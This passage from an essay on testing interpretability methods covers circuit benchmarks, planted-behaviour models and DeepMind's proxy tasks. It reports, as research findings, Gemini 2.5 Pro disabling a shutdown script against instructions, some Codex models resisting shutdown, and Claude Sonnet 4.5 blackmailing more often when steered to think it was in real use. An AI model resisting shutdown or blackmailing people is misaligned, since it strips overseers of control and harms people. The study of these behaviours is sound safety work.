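For the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing should average 0.5. Ordinary models have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measure how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

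faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with everything replaced) / (gap with the whole model − gap with everything replaced)

The gap is the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers. Mueller and colleagues calculate how far faithfulness is from 1 at many circuit sizes and combine the distances into one number, where 0 is best. These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
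|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

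Attribution patching with integrated gradients did well on all three models. Exact patching had the best score in the table on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can give a wrong estimate of what happens when several change together.

The choice of replacement values also affects scores. Attribution patching did far better on GPT-2 with values from another input than with averages, but slightly worse on the known circuit. Scores for ordinary models like GPT-2 favour methods that use values from another input, because the experiments that produce those scores use them too. Scoring against the known circuit doesn't give these methods that advantage.

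These differences may not be reliable because they come from only one known circuit. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of the noise. If a method does well on the built network but badly on GPT-2, researchers can't tell whether the built network is unrealistic or the faithfulness score is misleading unless they know GPT-2's true circuit.

Another part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers replace the supposed carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the method has found the right place, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that learns directions from labelled examples produced the expected answer 65% of the time at its best layer. Selected neurons reached 58%, and selected SAE latents 55%. Because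 nobody built the carry into Llama, a low score may mean either that the method failed or that Llama adds numbers some other way.

Mueller and colleagues keep part of the test data private and maintain a public leaderboard. This gives researchers shared data and code, and a reward for doing well on someone else's test. A 2025 workshop turned the benchmark into a competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only four teams took part, submitting ten methods in total. One successful entry recalculated each connection's importance on resampled data and discarded connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This was a direct response to the kind of instability that Méloux and colleagues measured.

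The competition's entries matched or beat strong existing methods on several tasks. However, the published results include no scores for the new circuit-finding methods on the network with the known circuit, the only network where researchers could check whether the chosen connections were right. The low turnout suggests that free data and a leaderboard are not enough to make testing popular, though one competition is weak evidence.

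Models with planted behaviours raise the same question about realism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained behaviours into language models in several ways and applied four methods to them, including steering and the Jacobian lens. The results depended strongly on the behaviour, the model's architecture and the training method. Large differences remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour.

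Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often produced models that were harder to interpret. A method's success rate on standard planted flaws, including those in auditing games, may therefore overstate how well it would work on more realistic ones. Planted flaws can still reveal that a method fails, since a method that misses an easy flaw is unlikely to catch a harder one.

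### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Researchers who lack known answers to check against can also test whether a method achieves something measurable. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, recommends organising research around *proxy tasks*. A team first chooses a real goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then chooses an objective task on current models that would indicate progress, such as suppressing that behaviour in a model that already shows it. If success on the task would not convince the team that it was closer to the goal, the team needs a different task.

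Researchers then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe and steering. They develop something more complicated only if these fail.

DeepMind's main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they stopped there without examining any activations. The new prompt tested the explanation, since Gemini could have kept resisting. The result did not extend to every model, as another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally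 resisted with the clearer prompt.

Google DeepMind recommends a time limit for projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task. Its own target is to see signs of progress within two weeks, though slower experiments may need longer. The researchers then look for a task that could confirm what they have found. If they can't find one, they can set one more time limit, and after that they should move on.

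The confirmation should not depend on interpretability concepts. In the team's view, showing that steering with a direction built from test-related prompts increases blackmail is stronger evidence than saying that a latent has a causal effect and seems to represent awareness of being tested. Anyone can observe blackmail, so the steering result doesn't rely on a label being right.

This approach takes less work because researchers try simple methods first, and it doesn't require ground truth. It also changes what counts as success within a team that adopts it. Researchers elsewhere may still find it easier to publish a new method than to show that an old one is good enough. A proxy task also measures usefulness more directly than faithfulness, since steering can work through a direction the model does not normally use.

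### Lindsey's use of tasks as a final check

DeepMind's post contrasts this approach with that of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful during research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many things until it understands what is going on.

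The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested began when researchers asked what the model would do if they steered it towards believing that it was in real use. It blackmailed people more often. Choosing steering directions by how much blackmail they caused would have ruined the experiment, because a researcher who tries enough directions will eventually find one that causes blackmail for unrelated reasons. The researchers could safely optimize how well steering suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, as long as they measured the rate of misbehaviour only afterwards.

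Researchers studying the "Assistant" character that chatbots adopt took longer to find a task. They explored for a month or two before noticing that one direction in the activations seemed to represent the character. They needed this finding to ask a measurable question, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if it had started with a task.

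DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training data, so that almost any investigation may turn up something new. It expects most other researchers to need stricter limits. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for free exploration comes mainly from a team in an unusually good position.

### Do proxies displace understanding?

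A proxy can stop measuring progress towards the real goal once researchers start optimising for it. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly. DeepMind recommends that researchers keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, try the method on different data, and replace the task when necessary. This relies on researchers to look for reasons to distrust good scores that benefit them. Private test data, like that of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, would be a more independent check.

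The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that a team cannot pursue understanding and measurable results side by side, because the metric displaces understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. Researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, so the method provides little understanding. It is also an unreliable monitor, because the sentences can describe thoughts that the model never had. The essay argues that researchers should commit to one aim.

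DeepMind replies to this kind of concern by pointing out that a task can test understanding. In the auditing game, for example, teams had to discover a hidden objective. Testing a prediction can also serve as a task. If a researcher thinks that a model refuses requests because of a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply. The team was also preoccupied with reconstruction scores in 2024, when it aimed to understand models in full, which weakens the claim that practical metrics are what displace understanding.

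The essay's objection is stronger when the task is to change behaviour. A team that only has to make a model refuse more often can succeed by trial and error without learning why the change worked. A company that only needs the change to be reliable may be satisfied with that, but it will have less basis for predicting when the change will fail.

A commenter on the post worried that such planning would prevent discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done badly if they had pursued only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They want some people to continue with it, but think it already attracts too many researchers because researchers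 enjoy it. They also say that the two-week limit is meant to prompt a decision about whether to continue, not to force researchers to stop.

DeepMind and its critics both argue from selected successes, so neither side has much systematic evidence. A fair comparison would also count the projects that produced nothing. DeepMind could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many explorations it abandoned at the two-week limit and how many of the findings that passed a proxy task later held up on newer models.
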